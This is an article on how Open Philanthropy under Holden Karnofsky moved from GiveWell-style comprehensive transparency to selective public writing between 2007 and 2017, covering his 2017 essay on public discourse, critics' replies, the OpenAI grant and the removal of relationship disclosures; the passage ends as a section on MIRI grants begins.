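# Holden Karnofsky's 2017 case for less public writing at Open Philanthropy

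## From GiveWell's openness to selective write-ups, 2007 to 2016

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaker. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator he had started with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. Publishing one's reasoning was close to a founding principle there. In September 2016 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy no longer wrote in detail about every grant. In February 2017 he published a separate, more general essay on why he now saw fewer benefits and more drawbacks in public discussion.

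### GiveWell's early attack on secretive foundations

GiveWell investigates charities, mostly ones that serve the world's poor, and recommends a few to donors. In its first year it also criticized large foundations for keeping so much to themselves. In mid-December GiveWell (2007) asked them whether they were an old boys' club or could show that they were real experts. Karnofsky was angrier two weeks later in GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility* (2007). He called it "the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time" for foundations to make multimillion-dollar decisions on confidential reasoning. He thought choosing where to give was so hard that even Bill Gates must benefit from more outside views.

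Karnofsky later named two beliefs behind the passage. He had thought that useful knowledge on any topic is widely scattered and that nobody can tell in advance who will have it, so the best way to find the truth is to publish one's views in detail and invite everyone to respond. He had also thought that foundations risk little by doing this because they don't answer to the public. He attributed their silence to fear of embarrassment, or to habits picked up from companies and government agencies with more to lose. Five years later, Karnofsky (2012) still held the second belief, complaining in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that nonprofits copied businesses by keeping information confidential instead of publishing it as a public good.

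Commenters on the GiveWell blog challenged the first belief almost at once. One pointed out that Gates already had advisory boards, expert staff and plenty of people to consult. Another, who signed as Caledonian, predicted that an open invitation would bring Gates a flood of scams and bad advice that wouldn't be worth sorting through. Within a day or so Karnofsky conceded that Gates was a poor example and that he had overstated the value of feedback to the foundation itself. He also thought he had given too little weight to the harm secrecy did to individual donors, who could have learned from what foundations knew.

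### One main donor instead of many small ones

In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm called GiveWell Labs to consider any giving opportunity in any field. Tuna and Moskovitz created Good Ventures that May, and according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Good Ventures*, Tuna made transparency and sharing knowledge core parts of it. By mid-2012, Karnofsky wrote, the two organisations planned to "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped, while each kept control of its own money. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, announced a new name for the joint work and explained that "open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about what it was doing. The project stayed inside GiveWell until June 2017, when it became a separate company.

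Open Philanthropy had much less need than GiveWell to persuade strangers. People who give on GiveWell's advice have usually never met the staff and have little besides the website to go on, so they have no particular reason to follow the advice if the published case is thin. Open Philanthropy's main donor was directly involved in its decisions. By GiveWell's account, Good Ventures had paid for most of the project's running costs and most of the grants it identified. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky explained that a "recommended" grant was one that an investigator had proposed and that he and Tuna had approved. Tuna could get her questions answered without anybody writing a web page. The wider audience was small too. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) described it as a few major philanthropists, whereas GiveWell addressed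 many individual donors.

GiveWell has kept the stricter standard. In *Our Approach to Transparency*, a policy page last revised in January 2024, it says it expects to publish a page for every grant it recommends. But after 2016 its staff left most of their reviews of possible charity programmes unpublished, because they preferred to spend the time assessing new opportunities. GiveWell called this "a substantial failure to be transparent", though it doubted that publication would have changed any recommendation. Open Philanthropy would make a similar choice to put investigating ahead of writing, and would consider it good management.

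Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs and followed GiveWell's rules on openness. In *GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky promised a list of the sources of its ideas, a full list of the proposals it considered and the complete materials from every deep investigation, except where confidentiality agreements forbade it. He wanted readers to need as little trust in the staff as possible. GiveWell also wanted to be able to document and publicly discuss any project that failed. Labs could count on about $1 million to give away at that point, and a small team with that budget could plausibly keep such a promise.

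The promise attracted a grant to GiveWell for the Open Philanthropy Project from the Fund for Shared Insight, a collaboration of funders. The grant came from a portfolio meant to make foundations more open. In an interview for Candid's *Transparency Chat*, the GiveWell analyst Eliza Scheffler said the team would publish reports on its grants and detailed follow-ups.

### "Challenges of Transparency"

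By September 2014, Karnofsky was somewhat less indignant that so few foundations explained themselves. In *Challenges of Transparency*, Karnofsky (2014) wrote that he no longer found this mysterious, and described the difficulties he had run into.

One difficulty with public writing was the risk to the brand. Almost nobody checks every footnote on a site like GiveWell's. Readers test a few claims and trust the rest, so one careless page can make them doubt the others. Staff therefore held back anything they had not checked and worded with care, and they put most public pages through a "vet", in which a colleague who had not worked on the page checked it statement by statement. Decisions about giving made this harder, since even the simple ones involve a lot of guesswork, which looks weak in print. One funder had told Karnofsky that they kept their reasoning private because it fell short of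 academic standards.

When a funder reports candidly on how its grants turned out, it is also reporting on its grantees, and good organisations may decide not to work with it. To reduce that risk, GiveWell sent prospective grantees examples of what it had written about others, gave them drafts to comment on, and let them withdraw private information, including the fact that they had taken part. Some pages took months to negotiate, and GiveWell was generally hesitant to publish a page that made a grantee very uncomfortable. So even when GiveWell was most open, it negotiated what it published, and its long write-ups from those years don't record everything the staff thought.

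Charities were also less familiar with public write-ups than with routine requests such as those for budgets. They might underestimate what a write-up would involve or fear that the funder would be careless with confidential information, so senior people on both sides had to discuss it. Karnofsky believed that the same openness would take far less effort if the practice were even moderately common.

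He still thought the benefits were larger. Writing for the public made staff check their own thinking, and grantees often corrected them on key points during negotiations. A sceptical reader could pick any surprising claim and click through to the reasoning behind it, which helped GiveWell's credibility even with people who relied on the sceptic's word. New donors had very little else to learn from. Karnofsky did not list the great hope of 2007, that strangers would offer unexpected insights. The corrections he did mention came from grantees before publication, and grantees might have made many of them on a private draft. He called transparency "a costly but essential goal", but said he would seriously consider dropping the emphasis on it if that ever looked likely to do more good.

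### The September 2016 update

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published an in-depth write-up of most grants. One of these, *Global Animal Partnership General Support 2016*, covers $500,000 over two years for a group that rates the welfare of farm animals. The page opens with a note that the grantee's staff had reviewed it, then explains the grant's purpose, the results Open Philanthropy hoped for, and the background to the cause. Open Philanthropy staff sometimes wrote very little, either to save time or because the grantee disliked what they would otherwise have written. They also saw some value in having a few short pages, so that a short page for a sensitive grant wouldn't stand out.

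Karnofsky (2016) ended the default on 16 September in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. He wrote that he and his colleagues had confused the idea that philanthropists should share what they learn with the idea that they should share nearly everything, so that outsiders could understand and criticise the reasoning behind every decision. The second goal suited GiveWell, which asks the public to follow its recommendations and offers transparency as a key reason to do so. For Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky now wanted readers to understand the big picture and the major choices, and he thought it could achieve this by publishing a lot without explaining each grant. For the same reason, the staff would say "openness" or "information sharing" instead of "transparency", which sounded too much like a promise of completeness.

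Detailed write-ups would continue for many grants, chiefly ones that represented Open Philanthropy's thinking well or seemed interesting to discuss. The staff also planned to keep up:

- a public grants database, which would in most cases give the date, amount and recipient of a grant even without a detailed write-up, with a link to its focus area;
- pages explaining the case for each focus area and the strategy within it;
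- blog posts on important changes of mind, and annual reviews;
- notes from some conversations, though programme officers (the staff who find and investigate grants in a field) tended not to publish talks with close contacts.

They would also share more with particular people whom they trusted to keep it confidential.

Open Philanthropy could delay even a grant's basic database entry. Karnofsky said it might do so when the entry could reveal tactics to opponents on a contested issue, when people were likely to misread the grant and a proper explanation would take a lot of time, or when publication might expose staff to harassment. Open Philanthropy would hold the entry back "until and unless" it had settled on a good way to communicate about the grant. Karnofsky expected this to be rare, but he set no time limit, and outsiders can't count grants that don't yet appear.

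### Why the costs had gone up

Karnofsky's main reason was that the grants had become harder to explain. GiveWell looks for charities whose case rests on information that it can publish and readers can verify. Open Philanthropy had dropped that test to consider riskier bets. In an essay earlier in 2016 on what it called "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy had presented this as a strength, arguing that philanthropists are well placed to back work that takes deep knowledge to appreciate and is hard to justify to a wide audience. The essay also raised the concern that staff would avoid a good grant because they anticipated the trouble of writing it up.

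His example was artificial intelligence. Ten days before the update, Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, described how he had gone from doubting to advocating funding for work on the risks of advanced AI. Two blog posts arguing for this cause had taken more than 70 hours of his time, plus time from many others, yet they gave only a broad outline and were far less thorough than a GiveWell recommendation.

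He didn't name the two posts, but they were almost certainly a pair from that spring. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would bring a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within 20 years. He then sorted his evidence by how far a reader could check it. Anyone could look up the expert surveys, but they would not have justified his view on their own. He put more weight on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends, and on their unpublished list of open problems in the field. He could think of no way for an outsider to reach the same view of those problems except by becoming an expert or building similar relationships with experts. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,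 he reported 25 further conversations with researchers, all in confidence, and acknowledged that he could not share every important input.

Seventy hours is a lot of a chief executive's time, but it went into the public case for an entire field, on a touchy subject, so it is weak evidence of how long a page on one ordinary grant would have taken. It is better evidence that more hours would not have closed the gap between the public case and the full one. Karnofsky thought this gap also reduced the benefits of publishing, because general readers who had seen only part of the case sent back few helpful criticisms. Open Philanthropy therefore relied mostly on people who already knew the subject. He made this argument much more forcefully in February 2017.

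Public writing could also cause controversy. In policy work, a detailed page could help opponents anticipate a grantee's next move. On AI, some people would see Open Philanthropy as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others would see it as overconfident and too enthusiastic about technology. Karnofsky thought his team had largely managed this so far, but it had taken a lot of time and care.

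Open Philanthropy had also made public write-ups more work by changing its own process. A programme officer used to write one document that made the case for a grant internally and then, after editing and clearance, explained it to the public. Under the new process, the officer wrote only for colleagues, and other staff produced a separate public page. Karnofsky judged this more efficient overall because it gave officers more time for their core job. But the whole public page was now extra work and required additional staff. The change also removed part of the 2014 case for openness, since writing the public page could no longer sharpen the thinking of the person deciding on the grant. One could accept all of this and still conclude that Open Philanthropy should reconsider the split rather than publish less.

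Open Philanthropy's grantmaking was also growing, though Karnofsky did not give this as a reason. It had recommended under $20 million of grants in 2015. Karnofsky wrote that the main goal for 2016 was to increase grantmaking, and the team expanded little that year. Writing in-depth pages on everything would have taken more and more of its time.

Karnofsky described the specific changes as "relatively minor" for the time being, and said the post mainly marked a gradual shift in thinking over several years. That was a fair description at the time, since Open Philanthropy planned to keep publishing most of the same material. He did not say what share of grants would get a detailed page or how much the other pages should contain. Later counts of write-up length help fill in those details. In June 2017, when Open Philanthropy became independent, Karnofsky renewed the commitment to openness and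 promised write-ups and updates on "many" of its grants.

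## The February 2017 post and the replies it drew

On 23 February 2017, five months after the change to grant pages, Karnofsky published a more general essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* (2017), he explained why he expected less from public discussion than he once had, and told critics what sort of response to expect. The essay contained no new rules for write-ups.

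Karnofsky was reacting to recent disagreements in the effective altruism movement about how people should behave in public discussions. Some of the frustration in those disagreements was with Open Philanthropy, and he preferred to set out his position once instead of answering scattered comments. He didn't say which disagreements he meant, but he mentioned that Vipul Naik, who compiles public lists of donations, had recently quoted Karnofsky's 2007 outburst about the arrogance of foundations. Ben Hoffman, who wrote critically about Open Philanthropy, read a draft of the post.

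Karnofsky used "public discourse" to mean writing that is open to anyone and mainly intended to explain the writer's thinking and get at the truth, rather than to raise money or promote a cause.

### What nearly ten years of publishing had taught him

The lack of benefits had surprised Karnofsky most. After almost a decade of putting the staff's reasoning online, he was "hard-pressed" to think of a case where a public comment from someone unexpected had raised an important new point and changed the staff's views. Their views had changed and people had raised new points, but the valuable criticism came from a fairly small group who read and thought about the subjects a great deal, followed the work closely, and usually came to know the staff. Comments from other people tended to be sensible but familiar, to seem unreasonable, or to be hard to understand.

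He conceded that in many of these cases the outsiders may have been right. People who have thought about a topic for years develop their own framework and find it hard to learn from anyone who starts from a different one. He compared this to academics, who are seldom persuaded by arguments from outside their field, sometimes with good reason and sometimes not. So his evidence is about what the staff learned from outsiders, which may be less than the outsiders had to offer. It is also only his recollection, with no count of comments received or decisions changed. The contests that Open Philanthropy later held for outside criticism are a better test.

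He had also come to think that public writing posed a greater risk to Open Philanthropy's reputation, which helped it hire and keep staff and get access to experts. Some people look for lines to quote in bad faith, and many who see the quotes never correct their first impression. Careless writing could also damage relations with the well-informed people whose feedback he valued most, and then Open Philanthropy would learn less overall.

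Karnofsky himself raised the possibility that he and his colleagues had wanted openness when they were outsiders desperate for information, and cared less about it once they were insiders who could usually get what they wanted. He thought this was part of the truth but that his other reasons mattered more. It's hard to see how he could tell, because an insider with plenty of expert friends will find that strangers add little, so this explanation and his other reasons both predict the experience he described. He also wrote that helpful surprises were hard to recall "especially in more recent years", which is what one would expect if strangers had been more useful when he knew fewer experts.

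The essay doesn't address the risk that people may not be candid with a funder in private. In an interview a year later with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose largest funder was Good Ventures, Karnofsky said that philanthropists never again tell a bad joke, because everyone laughs whether it's funny or not (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*). He thought one of the worst qualities in a programme officer was being someone people won't tell the truth to. If he was right, the experts who know a funder's staff well may be the best-informed critics but also have the most reason to be polite.

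Karnofsky still wanted to publish. He thought the public material had been a major net benefit to Open Philanthropy's reputation, especially with people who shared its values, some of whom later became informed critics. He still found writing sharpened his thinking, and he learned from readers' reactions which parts were most controversial. He also remembered being unable to find out how people at important institutions thought, and he wondered how the next generation of critics would develop if all serious conversations took place offline.

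### Who could expect an answer

Karnofsky was very selective about what he wrote in public. He wrote to set out basic ideas that he expected to link to repeatedly, to deal with a criticism that mattered to particular people whose relationships he valued, or to answer a question put directly to him. He tried to write for Open Philanthropy's most thoughtful critics, and did not attempt to correct every misconception. Critics could expect the following:

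- Open Philanthropy would answer a direct question in the comments on its own blog, even on an old thread. Karnofsky felt he owed a response to people who sent emails or came to events, too.
- He might not respond when someone mentioned Open Philanthropy on Facebook or in a forum comment, because he thought of those as other people's conversations.
- He would generally engage with a question if someone whose relationship he valued was curious about the answer and thought it was worth his time.
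- He usually addressed specific claims that were crucial to an argument against Open Philanthropy's actions. He often ignored side issues and vague complaints.
- With a long critique, he read the summary first. He did not feel obliged to read more than five pages just because they were about Open Philanthropy.

The promise about the blog was easy to check. Two days after the essay appeared, Naik noted that the only comment on "Radical Empathy", a recent Open Philanthropy post, was an unanswered question. The staff may just have been slow to reply. But the rules as a whole favoured people who already knew Karnofsky, or knew someone who did.

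He also asked critics to focus on important decisions where they could point to a specific better choice. He thought people in the movement spent too much effort on small inconsistencies, when a leader often has to knowingly accept a flawed option to save time. This is reasonable advice, but the 2016 change had made it harder to follow. A critic who argues that a large grant should have gone elsewhere needs to know what the staff expected it to achieve and what else they considered, which a short grant page usually leaves out. Karnofsky added that even a critic who picked the right decisions would often lack a lot of context.

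Before publishing, Karnofsky always showed drafts to the people he named, or to a sample of those whose views he discussed, unless they were outright adversaries. He told them when he planned to publish and that they had no editorial control. He corrected errors, and sometimes made small changes that would help a relationship while barely affecting the substance. He could see "essentially no case against this practice", which he said reduced the downsides of criticism for him by preventing mistakes and bad feeling. One commenter replied that the extra effort may put people off criticising at all, especially people who aren't public figures. That seems right, since a chief executive who sends a draft to a charity will get a prompt and careful reply, while an unknown critic who sends one to a major funder may get a few corrections or nothing. When people showed Karnofsky their own drafts, he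 mostly just fixed inaccuracies.

### What other readers would lose

The highest-rated comment on the essay was about what other people gain from reading Open Philanthropy's work. Karnofsky had said little about this and had mainly weighed the costs and benefits to Open Philanthropy itself. He had compared the organisation with academia, and the commenter pointed out that academics also publish to spread knowledge. As an organisation becomes more expert, it may gain less from publishing while its readers gain more. Others agreed from experience. One said that Open Philanthropy had saved them months of research, and another said that its published conversations and brief reviews of new fields were the first place they looked.

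Another commenter, James, had recently received a different foundation's private grant write-ups and found them very valuable. The foundation shared them only with a few like-minded funders and refused to let him post them, for much the same reasons Karnofsky gave. James still wanted them to be public, almost entirely for readers' benefit.

Karnofsky replied that he strongly preferred to publish anything useful that had no significant downside, and that the most helpful material was mostly not the riskiest. The comments partly support him. Apart from James, the people who described what had helped them named reports on whole fields and notes of conversations, which Open Philanthropy still planned to publish in some form, and none named its pages on individual grants. But they were looking for facts and ideas to build on, and someone judging how Open Philanthropy spent its money would have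 needed the grant pages most.

### Where the informed critics come from

Another commenter, whom Karnofsky addressed as John, thought that publishing might produce the insiders Karnofsky valued. A reader could find the public work, get interested, learn a lot, and then get to know the staff. Michael, who also commented, noticed that this made the test circular, because if people stop counting as members of the public once they start talking to Open Philanthropy privately, the public will never seem to help much.

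Suppose 1,000 people read Open Philanthropy's pages. None leaves a public comment that changes anyone's mind, but five become fascinated, follow the work for years, and eventually send private criticism that improves several grants. Anyone who looked only at the public comments would wrongly conclude that publishing had brought no useful criticism.

Karnofsky answered that this was possible and had happened in some cases, and that his essay had allowed for it. But he thought it was an argument for "sharing enough thinking to get potentially helpful people interested", not for anything close to comprehensive sharing. The example doesn't show how much is enough. If a handful of good essays would have attracted the same five people, the detailed grant pages attracted nobody extra. But perhaps two of the five were specialists who got involved because they read a detailed page on a grant in their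 field and thought it was mistaken. Open Philanthropy would then lose two of its five best critics by dropping such pages. Karnofsky gave no evidence either way, though his staff could have asked their most useful critics what they had read first.

The critics Karnofsky relied on in early 2017 had also been able to learn from years of detailed pages. If those pages had helped educate them, the damage from publishing less would show up only much later, when fewer new critics appeared.

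John also suspected that strangers sent poor comments because they didn't know anyone wanted good ones. He gave the example of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that accepts applications from anyone and reads around ten thousand a year. Traditional investors rely on personal referrals and pay little attention to business plans from strangers. John expected those plans to be worse than the ones Y Combinator receives, because good founders don't bother to send them. A traditional investor would therefore be wrong to conclude that open applications can't work. He suggested that Open Philanthropy publish research questions, highlight feedback that had helped, and add a line to its blog posts welcoming comments.

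Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy had already published lists of questions and asked for ideas, and that it generally thanked people for their input. He had also imagined himself still working in finance and following the organisation only occasionally, and doubted he would have had much new to tell it. A big, creative effort might bring in much better feedback, but he had no promising plan for one and less time to spend on it. His argument is stronger for technical subjects such as AI than for questions of judgement where almost anyone might notice a mistake.

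### Whether his views would harden

One sceptical commenter argued that people often become less open to sharp changes of course as they gain power, and always have reasons for it, so the commenter was wary of any particular explanation. They described Karnofsky's principles as a possible "future straightjacket". In a later comment, they added that a foundation using much the same methods as its peers can't expect to do much better than those peers.

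Karnofsky agreed with some of this. He wasn't sure the reasons he gave were the true ones, and he thought other people making a similar change might privately give much the same reasons. He also saw a significant risk that his views would harden, but he didn't think public discussion would do much to prevent it. The sceptic agreed, and recommended regular conversations in which people could try out half-formed ideas without being criticised for them. Karnofsky liked this idea but thought such conversations should be private, given what could happen to a careless remark in public. The sceptic suspected that people who are cautious in public are usually cautious in private too. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the evidence would be in the private conversations.

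### Naik's four complaints

Naik wrote the longest critique, in four parts. He began by saying that he had found several of Karnofsky's recent posts vague, and that he now believed this was because Karnofsky was trying to write things nobody could easily object to. Karnofsky denied trying to do this. He said the broad posts summarised views that rested on many premises, some of them hard to put into words, and he hoped they would help readers see where they disagreed.

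Naik then counted the comments on eight posts. The four he called vague had 1, 1, 6 and 8, and the four he called specific had 17, 14, 27 and 7. That is an average of 4 against about 16. But Naik had picked and labelled the posts himself, and they came from two blogs with different readers:

| | Posts Naik called vague | Posts Naik called specific |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy blog | 1, 1, 6 | 27 |
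| GiveWell blog | 8 | 17, 14, 7 |

Three of the vague posts were on Open Philanthropy's blog and three of the specific ones on GiveWell's, so some of the gap may just reflect GiveWell's larger following among ordinary donors. Another commenter thought that flawed or controversial posts attract the most comments while solid ones attract few. Naik acknowledged that Karnofsky wasn't trying to get more comments. The counts also don't measure how useful the comments were.

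Naik next complained that Karnofsky had generalised from one kind of openness, GiveWell's practice of publishing long explanations and waiting for replies. Other kinds include committing to a method before seeing the results, publishing machine-readable data, and developing code in public, and each has its own benefits. Naik mentioned someone called Issa, who had used Open Philanthropy's grants database to summarise trends in grants. Karnofsky agreed with nearly all of this, but said he had been describing his own experience, not making a claim about transparency in general. That is a fair reading of the essay, though it means other funders can't take much from it.

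Naik also objected to Karnofsky's definition of public discourse. He argued that if it excludes fundraising and promotion, it leaves out most of the ways openness helps a reputation, and the remaining effects are bound to look harmful. This was his weakest point, because Karnofsky had defined the term by the main purpose of the writing, so a truth-seeking post that also brought in money would still count. Karnofsky added that public writing had been good for Open Philanthropy's reputation overall, and that he was worried about less careful writing.

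Finally, Naik asked what the costs had been. Karnofsky had given no examples of harm, and Naik thought he was blaming hostile readers when the real problem was that clear explanations take time to write. Naik suggested he admit that it was often easier to spend millions of dollars than to explain why. Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy had suffered little harm so far, and that its caution was meant to prevent harm it thought possible. That caution may be why there was so little harm, so a clean record doesn't prove that the risk was small. But Karnofsky was only predicting damage to reputation and relationships, and staff time was the only cost he had shown to be large.

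### What he said later

Forum users were still linking to *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* in 2024. Grimes (2021) listed it among Karnofsky's writings in *AMA*, a call for questions before a conference session with him. Milan Griffes asked in the thread whether the post still basically reflected Karnofsky's feelings.

His later comments suggest that it mostly did. In *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky described his participation in comment threads as "extremely sporadic/sparse" and said he had once put off replying for months so he could do it in bulk. He still thought that how, when and whether one says something could matter a lot, because first impressions count with some of the people one most wants to reach. He thought this mattered less for people early in their careers.

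He also returned to how a funder should treat its critics, the subject of a note at the end of the 2017 essay. In the note, he said he tried not to think worse of anyone for a public statement that seemed wrong or badly argued, unless it was misleading or did real harm, and preferred to judge people by what they had accomplished. In 2018 he told Wiblin and Harris that he valued people who criticised him, but that many of those he dealt with didn't know this at first, and some perhaps never believed it. Years after the essay, when a group of critics wrote about the movement anonymously, Karnofsky thanked them and said it was unfortunate that they felt the need to hide their names. On how he judged potential grantees, he referred them to a section of "an old Forum post", almost certainly the 2017 note.

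## The OpenAI grant and the end of routine relationship disclosures

In March 2017, a month after Karnofsky's essay, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, an AI laboratory founded in 2015 that was then a non-profit. The deal gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy no longer wrote in detail about every grant, but it decided to explain this one, largely because of its size and unusual structure (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The grant was the first large test of how much outsiders could learn under the new policy.

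### What readers could check

OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years in general support, which it could spend as it saw fit. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He meant to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), serious analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

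Open Philanthropy's published argument began with the possibility that AI would transform the world within 20 years. If that happened, it thought, the laboratories building the technology would have far more influence than groups that only studied its risks. It saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the best examples of such laboratories. It expected a close relationship with one of them to help it understand the field, get to know top researchers and make safety work more respectable. OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, though it said it wouldn't be surprised if some appeared.

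At the bottom of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The disclosure changes how one reads the rest of the page, because Open Philanthropy had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. The advice may well have been right, but without the disclosure most readers would have assumed it came from people with no stake in the matter.

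### What Open Philanthropy kept back

Open Philanthropy expected readers to wonder why this grant was so much larger than its others on AI risk. It considered it "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking on this matter" and offered a few notes instead. It wrote, for example, that it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect, and that OpenAI had enough other funding not to become dependent on Open Philanthropy. In the notes, it explained why the grant was large, but not why it was $30 million rather than $10 million, or whether a smaller sum would have secured the board seat.

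The page does not discuss how the grant might do harm, whether by speeding up AI development or by making OpenAI look safer than it was. It also has no numerical forecasts. When Open Philanthropy did publish predictions, outsiders used them. Naik paid Issa Rice, who also worked with Open Philanthropy's grants data, to copy the predictions to PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts.

A reader called Milan asked on Open Philanthropy's blog why the board seat had not gone to an established expert on AI safety. Karnofsky replied that he and his colleagues had considered people from outside, and that he was consulting safety researchers heavily about his goals for the partnership, but he declined to explain how they had made the choice. He had promised in February to answer direct questions on the blog, and he did answer this one, but his reply gave Milan little help in judging the decision.

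Open Philanthropy thought another laboratory, Vicarious, might also be a suitable partner. It couldn't be confident, partly because Vicarious published much less about its research than OpenAI or DeepMind did.

### Hoffman's argument about trust

In April 2017, Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, made the grant part of a wider criticism of the effective altruism movement. In *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, he compared the movement to a small girl who was supposed to earn stickers for good behaviour but covered the whole chart with them herself. In his view, an organisation promises to do good, people trust it with money and attention, and it then treats that support as a reason to trust it with more. Hoffman called this a "moral confidence game".

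Hoffman began with GiveWell, whose staff predicted how much good a charity would do and checked that it carried out its work, but measured GiveWell's own impact by website visits and the money it moved. GiveWell had once estimated that VillageReach, which worked on vaccine supply in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000, and donors gave VillageReach over $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation. Hoffman learned by email that GiveWell had since come to doubt its original conclusion. GiveWell still counted the money towards its impact, and he could find no published check on the long-run results.

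Open Philanthropy then moved into areas where results were even harder to check. Hoffman argued that it went further with OpenAI by buying a say in someone else's organisation, which only makes sense if Karnofsky's judgement was better than that of the people running it. The evidence for his judgement was earlier grants whose results nobody had yet tested.

Hoffman thought the grant might be a small improvement, and accepted that insiders could know things that were difficult to explain. He wouldn't have worried about Karnofsky's family tie if the public case for the grant had been compelling. His main advice was to wait for results before giving Open Philanthropy's staff more responsibility. He was aiming this at four new donation funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism was promoting, all managed by people from GiveWell or Open Philanthropy.

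The replies exposed some mistakes. On the LessWrong copy of *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, the commenter pcm found a 2012 blog post in which GiveWell had publicly revised its view of VillageReach. Hoffman agreed that the post was straightforward, but thought GiveWell should also have put a warning on its impact page.

Another LessWrong commenter suggested that the board seat was just a sensible way to oversee a large donation. OpenAI's founders and backers had pledged $1 billion, but nothing obliged them to pay it. At a rough estimate of $9 million a year in running costs, $30 million would fund OpenAI for about three years. Someone replied by quoting the write-up, in which Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership. That was enough to establish the grant's purpose, but not whether the partnership was worth the money.

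A commenter on Hoffman's blog argued that Good Ventures didn't need to rely on reputation. The commenter said its founders could question the staff directly, and most grants would show results within about two years, by which time the founders would probably have spent less than a tenth of what they intended to give. That is a good reason for Tuna and Moskovitz to trust Open Philanthropy, but it doesn't help a member of the public decide whether to give to a fund run by Open Philanthropy's staff.

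Another commenter thought many people had trusted GiveWell because they had read its reasoning and found it good. Hoffman replied in 2019 that people were often surprised when he told them what GiveWell had never checked, so he doubted many had looked closely. Still, judging a funder by its arguments is reasonable when results are years away. That argument is a better defence of GiveWell than of Open Philanthropy, which had just told readers it couldn't convey its full thinking on the size of its biggest AI grant.

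### Taking down the disclosures

In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons. The staff had changed their minds about which information was important to share, and some disclosures "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and grantees". They kept a few, including the OpenAI disclosure, where people had already discussed the ties in public or where readers needed them to understand the basic case for a grant.

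Staff who investigated a grant still had to disclose any relevant relationship to the people who approved it. Open Philanthropy did not want to rule out grantees its staff knew personally, because it thought doing so would mean losing some of its best opportunities.

The privacy concern is fair. A disclosure can publicly reveal who someone lives with or is engaged to, and that person may be a junior researcher who never sought attention. But Open Philanthropy could have addressed much of this concern with a vaguer sentence, such as "the investigator has a close personal tie to a senior employee of the grantee". Readers would then know to be careful without learning about anyone's home life.

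Most disclosures had been on grants in other fields, but AI grants were unusually likely to carry one. On 12 August 2017 Rice, under the username riceissa (2017), posted a table of Open Philanthropy's grants with a column headed "disclosed", which appears to mark those whose pages carried a relationship disclosure:

| Focus area | Grants in the table | Marked "disclosed" |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 11 | 6 |
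| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | 13 | 2 |
| Animal welfare | 46 | 4 |

Across all focus areas, 26 grants have a mark. The six marked AI grants made up about 83% of the AI money in the table, mostly because of the OpenAI grant. A mark doesn't show how close the tie was, and AI safety was then so small a field that a knowledgeable grantmaker would inevitably know many of the grantees. But readers also found the work in this field especially hard to judge for themselves.

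Before the change, the absence of a disclosure on a grant page was some evidence that the staff had no important relationship to report. Afterwards, it could just as easily mean that they had one and had kept it private.

Open Philanthropy later built a more elaborate internal system for handling conflicts of interest. According to the summary on its website in 2025, each grant investigator keeps a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and decides what to do about each serious conflict. The investigator may have to tell the other approvers, get an independent reviewer to evaluate the grant, or leave the investigation.

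This is probably a better safeguard against bias than a disclosure on a public page, since lawyers, unlike readers, can take an investigator off a grant. But outsiders see only the rules, not how often anyone has stepped aside. The legal team also consults the organisation's leaders about conflicts, and it's unclear from the summary who handles a conflict involving the leaders themselves. In the OpenAI case, the executive director had the closest ties.

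### Two grants to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does research intended to reduce the risks from advanced AI. It got one grant in August 2016, just before the change to write-ups, and a much larger one in October 2017, so the two grant pages make a useful comparison.

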